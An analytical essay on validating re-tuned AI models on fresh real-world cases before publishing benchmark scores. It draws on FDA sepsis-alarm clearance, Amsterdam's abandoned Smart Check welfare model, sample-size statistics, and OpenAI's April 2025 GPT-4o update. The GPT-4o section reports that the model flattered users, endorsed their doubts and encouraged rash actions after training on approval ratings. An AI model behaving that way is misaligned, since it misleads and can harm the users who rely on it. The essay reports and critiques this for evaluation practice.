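A change control plan is available only for software that counts as a medical device, and for years it was unclear whether sepsis alarms did. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises doctors, if they can review the basis of its advice and don't have to rely mainly on it. The FDA issued new guidance on this exemption in January 2026, and its March presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), lists software that detects sepsis from a patient's information and alerts staff as an example of a device. Such an alarm gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision,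 and people are more likely to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it when a decision is urgent.

The FDA therefore regulates sepsis alarms as medium-risk devices that need clearance before sale. The change control plan remains optional. A manufacturer that doesn't propose one must follow the ordinary rules, which require a new clearance for a large enough revision.

On 30 April 2026, the FDA cleared a sepsis alarm from Bayesian Health, which the company says is the first continuously running AI alarm to be cleared. According to the FDA's summary of the evidence (FDA, 2026), the company tested the alarm on 7,732 hospital visits, and doctors reviewed the records of every patient who might have had sepsis. To pass, the alarm had to meet a target set in advance, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval above 80% for both sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients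 without sepsis who triggered no alert). Specificity passed easily at 89.5%, but sensitivity failed at 79.4%, with an interval from 74.2% to 84.6%. With only 233 sepsis cases, the alarm would have needed a sensitivity of about 85% to pass.

The FDA cleared it anyway, citing its overall performance and its similarity to a sepsis product already on the market. Under a change control plan, a revised version that missed its pass mark in this way should not be released without a new application. The test also counted an alert as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis. Some correct alerts may therefore have been for patients whom doctors were already treating. The summary gives no separate figure for alerts that came before treatment and no results on deaths.

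The clearance letter mentions no change control plan and refers the company to the general guidance on when a modified device needs a new clearance. The company does have a plan to monitor the alarm's accuracy in hospitals, investigate any decline and take corrective action if necessary.

Epic's alarm had no FDA clearance in 2022, according to MedTech Dive. Bayesian Health (2026) announced in May that its product was the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to obtain clearance, which implies that Epic's still had none. A product without authorisation cannot have an approved change control plan, so no such plan governed the move from version 1 to version 2 or the separate tuning at each hospital.

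That leaves hospitals to do the checking. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1. An organisation still on version 1 could run version 2 for a few months without showing its alerts to staff before switching. If version 1's live alerts influenced the sepsis labels, they would favour version 1, so a better result for version 2 would be more convincing than in the four-site study.

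## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, corrected and then piloted

Amsterdam tested a corrected model on live cases before deciding whether to adopt it. The city had built the model, called Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications for investigation, and an early test showed that it wrongly flagged too many people with a migration background. The city fixed this on past data, but when it ran the corrected model on new applications in 2023, the improvement did not persist.

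The nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Its *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the data analysis, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story of the project. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals. The officials couldn't reproduce all of the city's earlier figures exactly, but the differences didn't change the findings.

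### How Smart Check chose applications

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. In more than half of these cases, they find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over this first screening and send fewer people to the investigators, who would find a problem in a larger share of the cases they received.

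Amsterdam wanted the model partly to protect welfare recipients, who have to pay back any excess they receive. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the goal as keeping vulnerable residents out of debt, more than catching as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. It also wanted to avoid repeating a recent national scandal, in which the government, with the help of an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

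Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each fact about an applicant adds to the risk score. It used 15 facts, including earlier benefit claims, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. An application that scored above 0.56 counted as "investigation-worthy".

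### The fairness measure

The city judged the model by how evenly it spread the burden of needless investigations. For each group of applicants it calculated

wrongly flagged share = (applicants flagged without good reason) / (all applicants in the group)

Suppose 1,000 Dutch citizens and 400 other people apply. The model flags 250 of the Dutch citizens, 100 of them wrongly, and 130 of the others, 52 of them wrongly. It therefore wrongly flags 10% of Dutch applicants and 13% of non-Dutch applicants, a rate 30% higher for the second group. But 40% of the flags are wrong in both groups, so the model would count as fair if judged only by how reliable its flags are.

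The first version of Smart Check had the same ambiguity.

| First version of the model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rightly or wrongly | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

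The model treats non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the measures, but on the last its flags are less reliable for Dutch applicants. The city considered the last measure too focused on efficiency and chose its own measure because needless investigations harm people.

When the true rate of problems differs between groups, an imperfect model can't be equal across groups on all of these measures at once, but a more accurate model can sometimes narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the conflict between the measures by describing it as mathematically guaranteed.

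### Bias on past applications, and the correction

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

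Unusually, the city measured its caseworkers the same way. Their errors, by contrast, fell more often on women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western cases, of which 40 and 60, respectively, warranted investigation. Each of those 40 Western cases could get a weight of 1.25 and each of those 60 non-Western cases a weight of 0.83, with the two weights swapped for cases that did not warrant investigation. Both groups would then count as having 50 cases out of 100 that warranted investigation. This weighting makes facts that tend to go with nationality less useful for the model's predictions. The city's weights followed this pattern, and the city did not try to correct for any other characteristic.

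On past data, the correction made the share of applicants wrongly flagged almost equal for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal testing, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the reweighting widened that gap. The city missed this side effect because it hadn't looked at parenthood.

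In spring 2023 the city submitted Smart Check to the Algorithm Register, a public register run by the Dutch government. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process does on almost all sensitive characteristics, and judges applications better than a staff member can.

### The live pilot

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. It ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the register. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. An enforcement officer checked whether a flagged application warranted an investigation, a second officer carried it out, and a third employee made the final decision on the benefit.

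The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

| Process and data | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, past applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

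The model also failed at its main purpose. It sent more people for investigation instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that warranted investigation. The strength of the second finding depends on what the city compared. According to Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports states that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If so, the city must have compared the model's results with caseworkers' results on earlier applicants, who may have been easier or harder to judge.

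Rutger Groot Wassink, Amsterdam's alderman for social affairs, told the city council late in November 2023 that the pilot was over.

### Why the correction did not hold

The excessive flagging is the easiest failure to explain. The city had trained the model on people caseworkers already found suspicious, and more than half of those cases were worth investigating. The old process flagged only about 7% of the general welfare population. A threshold that suits the first group will flag far too many people in the second. The ratio of wrong flags to missed cases was much higher in the pilot than in the earlier tests, which fits this explanation. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

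The reversal in bias is harder to explain, because a lower rate of real problems would, on its own, probably have pushed the nationality gap the other way. The figures for the first model imply that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch ones had nothing worth investigating. If the city checked the reweighted model on a similar mix, wrongly flagging equal shares of the two groups would mean that the model still flagged blameless non-Dutch applicants about 1.3 times as often as blameless Dutch ones. Where nearly everyone in both groups is blameless, it would then wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often, but in the pilot it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often.

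The reweighting may have overcorrected, but that can't easily explain the change for women, because nobody had corrected the model for sex. On past data, the reweighted version still wrongly flagged men more often. It wrongly flagged women more often only on the new applications, which suggests a change in who was applying, a change in how officers judged the flags, or chance.

Chance could plausibly explain the pilot's gap between women and men. If the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be 12.2%. That 2.2-point difference is 1.4 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative gap would be about 2.1 standard errors, which chance would produce about one time in thirty. Comparisons by nationality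 are even less certain if one group is much smaller than the other. The city also checked several characteristics at once, which made it more likely to find a gap somewhere by chance.

The labels were unreliable too. The city admitted that deciding what was "investigation-worthy" involved subjective interpretation, and so did deciding which flags were wrong. If officers cleared women or Dutch applicants more readily, any screening method would seem to flag those groups wrongly more often. That would fit the similar pattern of errors among caseworkers and in the pilot, but it fits less well with the first test, in which experts reviewed the flags and found more errors against men. To find out, the city would have needed two officers to judge the same applications independently, without knowing the applicants' sex or nationality.

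There is therefore good evidence that the changed population caused the excess flags, but the cause of the reversed bias remains unknown. The pilot used only the reweighted model, so its results don't show whether the original model would have treated the same applicants better or worse.

### What the pilot cost and what it prevented

The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000 in staff time and other expenses, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. That is less than a quarter of the savings it had expected in one year. At the pilot's pace, Smart Check would have screened roughly 6,000 applications a year, flagging more people than before with no better success at finding problems. The city would have had good reason to go ahead if it had looked only at past data. It went further than the companies that republished corrected error rates for their face classifiers by testing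 the correction on new cases and acting on the result.

The trial still exposed real applicants to needless investigations. The city could have avoided this by first running the reweighted model on new applications without acting on the results, as it had done with the original model on earlier applications.

Stopping the pilot also didn't remove the bias in the existing process. A 2024 draft letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, lists the safeguards in the manual system. A second person checks every decision, staff can take training on prejudice, and the city doesn't ask applicants about religion or origin. But Smart Check was biased even though it didn't use nationality. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

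The register entry now lists Smart Check as out of use. As of its last update in September 2025, the entry still included the claims that the model was fairer and more accurate than staff, but not the pilot results that contradicted them.

### Disagreement over the lesson

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, but wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Groot Wassink thought it would be very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown "enormous bias". Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, later ruled out using AI to evaluate applicants again and suggested that the city had started with a system that was too complicated.

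Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was uneasy about stopping because it meant returning to a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, likewise asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city's executive had made a related argument in October 2023, between the pilot and the announcement. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), its reply to the local audit office, argued that well-designed algorithms can reduce bias and that banning them would be undesirable, though the executive agreed to approve high-risk ones itself.

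The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart, who had informally advised the city, objected before the pilot that reweighting can hide unfairness within a group. A model that wrongly flags 10% of migrants and 10% of everyone else could still wrongly flag 5% of migrant men and 15% of migrant women. The published analysis can't rule this out, because it compares groups on one characteristic at a time. More fundamentally, de Zwart objected to a government using data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do.

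The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, had reached a similar view earlier. Its feedback led the city to drop age and several other variables, but in March 2022 it called for the experiment to end, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That figure somewhat understates the case for the model, which was also meant to catch honest mistakes that could leave people in debt. *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, published on the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, credits the council with "valuable input" but doesn't mention that it wanted the project stopped.

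Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, was not surprised by the pilot's result and considered the caseworkers' process discriminatory too. This kind of opposition may be hard to remove through better design. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, which uses Smart Check as an example, reports research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI.

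Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), which reports the judgment of an outside expert committee, takes a middle position. It concludes that cities may use algorithmic risk profiles to select existing welfare recipients for re-examination, under strict conditions. A longer pilot with more applicants might have shown whether Smart Check could meet such conditions. It would not have resolved the objections of the Participation Council or de Zwart, who opposed scoring applicants at all. De Zwart suggested the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied for it.

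## Checking on fresh real-world cases before publishing a new score

Amsterdam tried its corrected model on new applications and dropped it after seeing the results. A developer that re-tunes a model against a benchmark could do something similar. It would run the old and new versions on a real-world sample, and publish the new benchmark score only together with the outcome. The argument for this proposal has four premises:

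1. After re-tuning, the old test set no longer measures how much the model has improved.
2. Readers take a published score as a claim about how well the model works in use.
3. A developer can get a real-world sample at a tolerable cost.
4. A later correction doesn't undo decisions that people have already made because of the score.

None of them is true without qualification.

### What the old test set can still measure

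The studies of test-set reuse are evidence against the first premise. In the Delft experiment, tuning on the test set had only a mild effect, and it barely changed the rankings when everyone did it. Some score increases, such as the improvement in Microsoft's face classifier, are also far too large to be due to luck.

These results refute the premise as worded, because the old test set still gives information about the gain, though with an upward bias that readers can't see. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, choosing among just three variants produced a detectable bias on four of the five benchmarks. The reassuring studies also deal mainly with test-set gain. Rankings on a benchmark would look just as stable if every developer had taught its model to satisfy the same quirk of the scoring program. The argument needs only the weaker premise that the old test set can't show how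 much of a rise is real, and these results don't refute that.

### What readers take a score to mean

A developer can reply that it claimed only what it measured. If the billing company's assistant got 78% of the benchmark questions right, then "78% on the benchmark" is true, and a careful buyer will try its own enquiries on the assistant before signing a contract. Researchers reading a leaderboard mostly want to compare methods and may not care about any particular use.

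Companies put scores in launch announcements because buyers treat them as evidence of usefulness. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from NIST's AI centre, that claims about AI systems often don't match what a benchmark measured. Their example is a claim about mathematical reasoning based on accuracy at answering maths problems. NIST also expects benchmark reports to influence purchases. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* mentions procurement decisions as one reason for better practice and invites comments from procurement specialists.

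This is evidence that scores affect decisions, but it doesn't show how literally buyers take them. A large company that runs its own trial is harder to mislead than a small one that can't. The premise is strongest for scores in advertising and public registers, and weakest for research leaderboards.

### What a real-world sample costs

The billing company can do this check with a modest amount of work. If it needs 860 enquiries, each answered by both versions, and a staff member takes five minutes to judge each reply, the judging will take about 143 hours, or roughly a month's work for one person.

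This check would take other developers much more work. A sepsis alarm's sensitivity depends only on the patients who have sepsis, so if 4.1% of patients develop it, a developer would need records from about 21,000 patients to get 860 cases. If the outcome depends on what people do with the model's output, the developer needs a trial with human participants, which takes even more work. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is about the methodological problems of such trials. An academic group may have no users to sample, and a general-purpose chatbot has too many uses for any one sample to cover.

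Privacy is another obstacle, since real cases contain people's personal details. In March 2026 NIST announced a collaboration with OpenMined, whose software is meant to let evaluators test models while developers and data owners keep their material secure. A simpler arrangement worked in Amsterdam, where officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and handed over only the totals.

Checking fresh cases is therefore manageable for a company if its product is already in use and the outcome it checks is common and easy to judge. The maker of a general chatbot could sample its two or three main uses and limit its claims to those. A group without users should say that it has no evidence from real-world use.

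### Whether a later correction is good enough

Developers can change software quickly, and waiting has drawbacks too. Hospitals that switched to version 2 of Epic's sepsis alarm got a more accurate alarm, and a long delay would have left their patients with the less accurate one.

However, the proposal delays the score, not necessarily the model. The billing company can release the corrected refund rule today and hold back the 78% until it has judged its sample. For a medical device, though, the evidence should come before the release. A buyer who signs a three-year contract because of the 78% can't easily get out of it when a correction appears two months later, and may never see the correction. Amsterdam's register entry still describes Smart Check as fairer than staff, two years after the pilot. Checking before publishing matters less for a free chatbot, because people can stop using it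 at any time.

Delaying a score to check fresh cases hurts the developer more than its customers. Rivals that publish unchecked scores will get attention first, so a company has little commercial reason to adopt the rule alone. A leaderboard operator or a large buyer could remove that disadvantage by requiring the check from every developer.

### The procedure

For the billing company, the full check would go like this:

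1. Write down the outcome and the pass mark before collecting any cases. The outcome might be that the reply would have settled the customer's problem without a second enquiry. The pass mark might be that the new version settles more of them than the old one, by a margin that is statistically significant.
2. Freeze the new version, including its prompt and settings.
3. Draw enquiries at random from those that arrive after the freeze, taking no more than one from each customer.
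4. Run the old and new versions on every enquiry, with the same limits on time and length as in the live product.
5. Remove the version names, shuffle the replies, and have experienced billing staff judge them.
6. Publish both versions' results next to the new benchmark score, whatever they turn out to be, along with the number of variants tried.

Waiting for new enquiries in step 3 ensures that nobody has tuned the model on them and that they aren't in its training data. Step 3 uses only one per customer because several messages from the same person aren't independent cases.

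Fixing the rules in advance stops a developer from looking at the results and then picking the outcome that improved. *Qistas* (2026), a test of fairness in language models, fixed its sample sizes by calculation beforehand, and raised one from 30 pairs of prompts to 50 because 30 could have revealed only flagrant bias. It also programmed its analysis software to report any group with fewer than 25 pairs as an "insufficient sample", so nobody could decide later to draw a conclusion from it.

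Language models add randomness of their own, because the same model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a null test, which compares two sets of answers from one unchanged model. If the billing company ran this test on its old version and found a "significant" improvement, it would know its method was flawed. The same paper cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A developer who relied on such errors would mistake many chance differences for real ones.

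Blinding is imperfect, because staff will soon be able to tell the versions apart if the new one writes longer replies or formats dates differently. They can still judge more fairly if they don't know which style belongs to the version the company hopes to sell. An AI judge would be cheaper, but the company should first compare its ratings with people's on some of the cases, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends.

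### Why choosing between variants uses up the sample

Running its ten best variants on the real-world sample is a sensible way for the company to choose which one to release, but the winner's result is then too high for the same reason that a winning benchmark score is.

Suppose that the ten variants and the old version are equally good, each settling 70% of enquiries, and that the scores of any two of these versions are correlated at 0.75. On 860 enquiries, the best of the ten will beat the old version by an average of 1.2 points through luck. If the company tests only one variant, it will wrongly find a significant improvement about one time in forty, but if it tests all ten and reports the best, this rises to about one time in seven.

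A retest after a failure also needs new cases, since the engineers will probably have read the old ones. A company that gets enquiries every day only has to wait for new ones to come in, but a hospital may need many months to collect them. If the company wants to use real cases both to choose a model and to confirm the choice, it can divide them into separate sets beforehand, as SIREN does with benchmark questions.

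If a team knows only that its model passed on a sample, and nobody has read the individual cases, the team has learned very little about that sample. Reusing it once would probably do little harm, but fresh cases would also reflect changes in what customers ask.

### How many cases the check needs

The number of fresh cases needed depends on the smallest change worth detecting, δ, and on the accepted risks of finding a difference that doesn't exist and of missing a real one. Researchers usually set the first risk, the significance level, at 5%. They commonly choose 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ. These choices give the constants 1.96 and 0.84 in the formulas below.

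If each version gets different cases, and about a share p of them succeed, the number needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

For a 3-point change near 70%, this is 7.84 × 0.42 / 0.0009, or about 3,660 cases per version.

If both versions get the same cases, what matters is d, the share of cases on which one succeeds and the other fails. Cases that both versions get right, or both get wrong, carry no information about which is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains. The number needed is

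n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

With disagreement on 10% of cases, this comes to 7.84 × 0.0991 / 0.0009, or about 860 cases. In a typical sample of that size, the new version would succeed on about 56 cases where the old one failed, and fail on about 30 where the old one succeeded. Both versions would get the same result on the other 774, so those cases would not affect the comparison.

| Design | Cases to detect a 3-point change | Cases to detect a 2-point change |
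|---|---|---|
| Different cases for each version | 3,660 per version | 8,230 per version |
| Same cases, 20% disagreement | 1,730 | 3,910 |
| Same cases, 10% disagreement | 860 | 1,950 |
| Same cases, 5% disagreement | 430 | 970 |

The billing company's real gain was 2 points, so it would need about 1,950 enquiries to have a good chance of detecting it. A sample of 860 would have a margin of error of about 2 points either way, which is still informative but too wide to reliably distinguish that gain from no gain.

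Disagreement rates vary a lot. In *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for software that directs requests in twelve languages, the five best fine-tuned systems disagreed on only 3.6% of items on average. In one comparison from the study of long-video questions, two methods disagreed on 35 of 200 items (17.5%), and the test could reliably detect only differences of at least 8.3 points. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated how many questions were needed to compare 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. Testing both models on the same questions reduced that number by a factor of 2.15 for the median pair and 5.39 for the best. The 10% example corresponds to a factor of about 4.2, which is optimistic for two unrelated models but plausible for two versions of one model. A developer can estimate the disagreement rate, d, from a small pilot on older cases.

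Using the same cases for both versions doesn't always let a company measure real outcomes, and the formula doesn't account for this. Two versions of a sepsis alarm can score the same patient, because one can run silently. But a customer with a billing problem gets only one reply, so staff have to judge from the text whether the other would have solved the problem. That doesn't work for a long conversation, because the customer's next message depends on the first answer. To measure what customers do, a company must give the two versions to different customers at random and accept the larger figure of 3,660 per version.

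A developer may only want to show that a re-tuned model has not become worse in use. A nonsignificant result doesn't establish this, because a small sample can miss even a large decline. The developer has to set a margin beforehand and show that any decline is smaller. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses a two-sided version of this test, which a model passes only if the whole confidence interval lies within the margin. Ruling out a decline of 2 points or more would take about 1,550 cases if the two versions are equally good and disagree on 10% of cases.

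### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tried a new version of GPT-4o on live users before releasing it to everyone, but the trial missed a serious fault. The company had not published a new benchmark score for the update, so this case is evidence about checking a model in real-world use, but not about publishing a new score afterwards.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked the new version. The company scored the model offline on test questions covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Its own experts spent time talking to the model, and it ran safety evaluations. Then the company gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, a live comparison of two versions, and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between replies, and how they used the product.

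The offline results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version, but some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive response and completed the release on 25 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. By Sunday the 27th it was clear that the model was flattering people, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

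OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, acknowledges that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

The A/B test met much of the procedure's requirements by comparing two versions on new requests from real users, but it failed because it measured the wrong outcome. The training had rewarded replies that users approved of, and the test measured approval again, so neither could reveal when a reply pleased a user but gave them bad advice. A test with ten times as many users would have measured approval more precisely and led to the same decision.

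Developers can choose the wrong outcome to measure, even if they write it down in advance. OpenAI made this mistake when it believed that users' reactions in its A/B test were a good guide. Requiring a real-world sample to measure the outcome that matters would exclude the A/B test by definition, but it would be of little help in practice to a developer who is wrong about which outcome that is.

OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company's launch checks didn't include a test for it. OpenAI could have taken conversations in which users described a rash plan and asked independent judges whether the replies were honest. This test would have worked because somebody had already thought of the problem. For problems that nobody had thought of, the experts' vague unease was the most useful evidence OpenAI had, and a strict pass mark would have meant ignoring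 it.

The procedure therefore needs an exception that lets developers hold back a model that has passed if they have doubts the procedure did not anticipate. They may never use such doubts to approve a model that has failed, because a fixed pass mark is mainly useful for stopping developers from explaining away bad results. OpenAI has since made a commitment close to the first part of this rule, saying it would block launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good.

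### Cheaper alternatives

A developer that accepts all four premises may still prefer something cheaper than a real-world sample, such as a fresh test set. But a fresh test set would miss benchmark-specific gains such as the one from the billing company's date instruction. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on secret data. It has three initial tests, on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and NIST (2026) reports results from a single model. In the programme's *FAQs*, NIST warns against expecting results on these tasks to resemble results on new data and tasks.

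The programme could still come close to a real-world check for some users, because organisations can submit their own unpublished data and a task to perform on it. A hospital that supplied patient records with known outcomes would learn how well several models do on patients like its own. But developers who keep resubmitting improved models after seeing their scores would gradually tune them to the secret data too.

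Disclosure, which the Delft researchers favour, takes even less work, and it would be more useful if it included the number of variants tried. A reader who knows that a company picked the best of 30 similar variants on 500 questions can estimate that luck contributed about 2 points of an 8-point gain, but can't tell whether the other 6 would help a customer. The number of variants is also hard to define when a program generates thousands of prompts and drops most of them after a few questions.

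A company could also attach a label such as "re-tuned, not rechecked in use". This is honest and suits small developers who have no users to sample, but readers would soon ignore the label if nearly every score carried it. It would work better if developers could have it removed by supplying evidence, just as new votes removed LMArena's "provisional" mark.

In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users and widens access if nothing goes wrong. Of these alternatives, it is the most likely to reveal failures that nobody anticipated. OpenAI noticed the flattery within two days of full release, so a slower expansion, with staff reading conversations at each stage, might have exposed far fewer people to it. The company's small trial shows that a slow release isn't enough if staff watch only the approval ratings. OpenAI now plans to let volunteers try some models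 in an "alpha" phase before launch, though volunteers may not resemble other users. A staged release also makes users bear the risk of the test, which is hard to justify for a sepsis alarm that could run silently first.

The right choice depends on how people will use the score. Disclosure and a fresh test set are probably enough for a research leaderboard. If a company uses the score to sell a product, buyers need the comparison on real cases. If errors can injure people or cost them their income, the developer should first run the new version on live cases without anyone acting on its output, then release it in stages.

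### Current guidance

In January 2026, NIST published draft voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks for AI. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's advice to report qualified claims and release test transcripts. The Princeton researchers also wanted NIST to treat reliability as a separate goal. In more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models, they found that accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had improved only marginally. An assistant that settles 70% of enquiries might fail on the same identifiable 30% every time or fail unpredictably, and a company can plan around only the first kind of failure. A real-world sample would reveal the difference only if the developer ran each case several times, as the Princeton team did with five runs.

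The International Network's July 2026 guidance treats preregistration (agreeing on the research plan before collecting data) as best practice and recommends calculating how many test items to use. It also recommends that prompts and tasks resemble real usage when a test is meant to show how useful a model is to customers. But the guidance covers only automated tests, not studies of people using AI, and it doesn't address how to interpret results. An evaluator could follow all of it without collecting any cases from actual use.

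NIST's later drafts focus more on outcomes. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a four-stage method for assessing an AI system's real-world effects, and each organisation chooses tests to suit its own goals. That flexibility is useful to a buyer, but a developer could use it to choose a flattering outcome. In November, NIST opened another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until 22 February. It covers how to evaluate uplift, the improvement that AI makes to what people can do. Keller and colleagues describe evaluation after deployment as necessary but often neglected, and they list as an open question how well earlier tests predict its results.

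The FDA's optional change control plans for medical devices come closest to the full procedure, because manufacturers set the tests and pass marks in advance.
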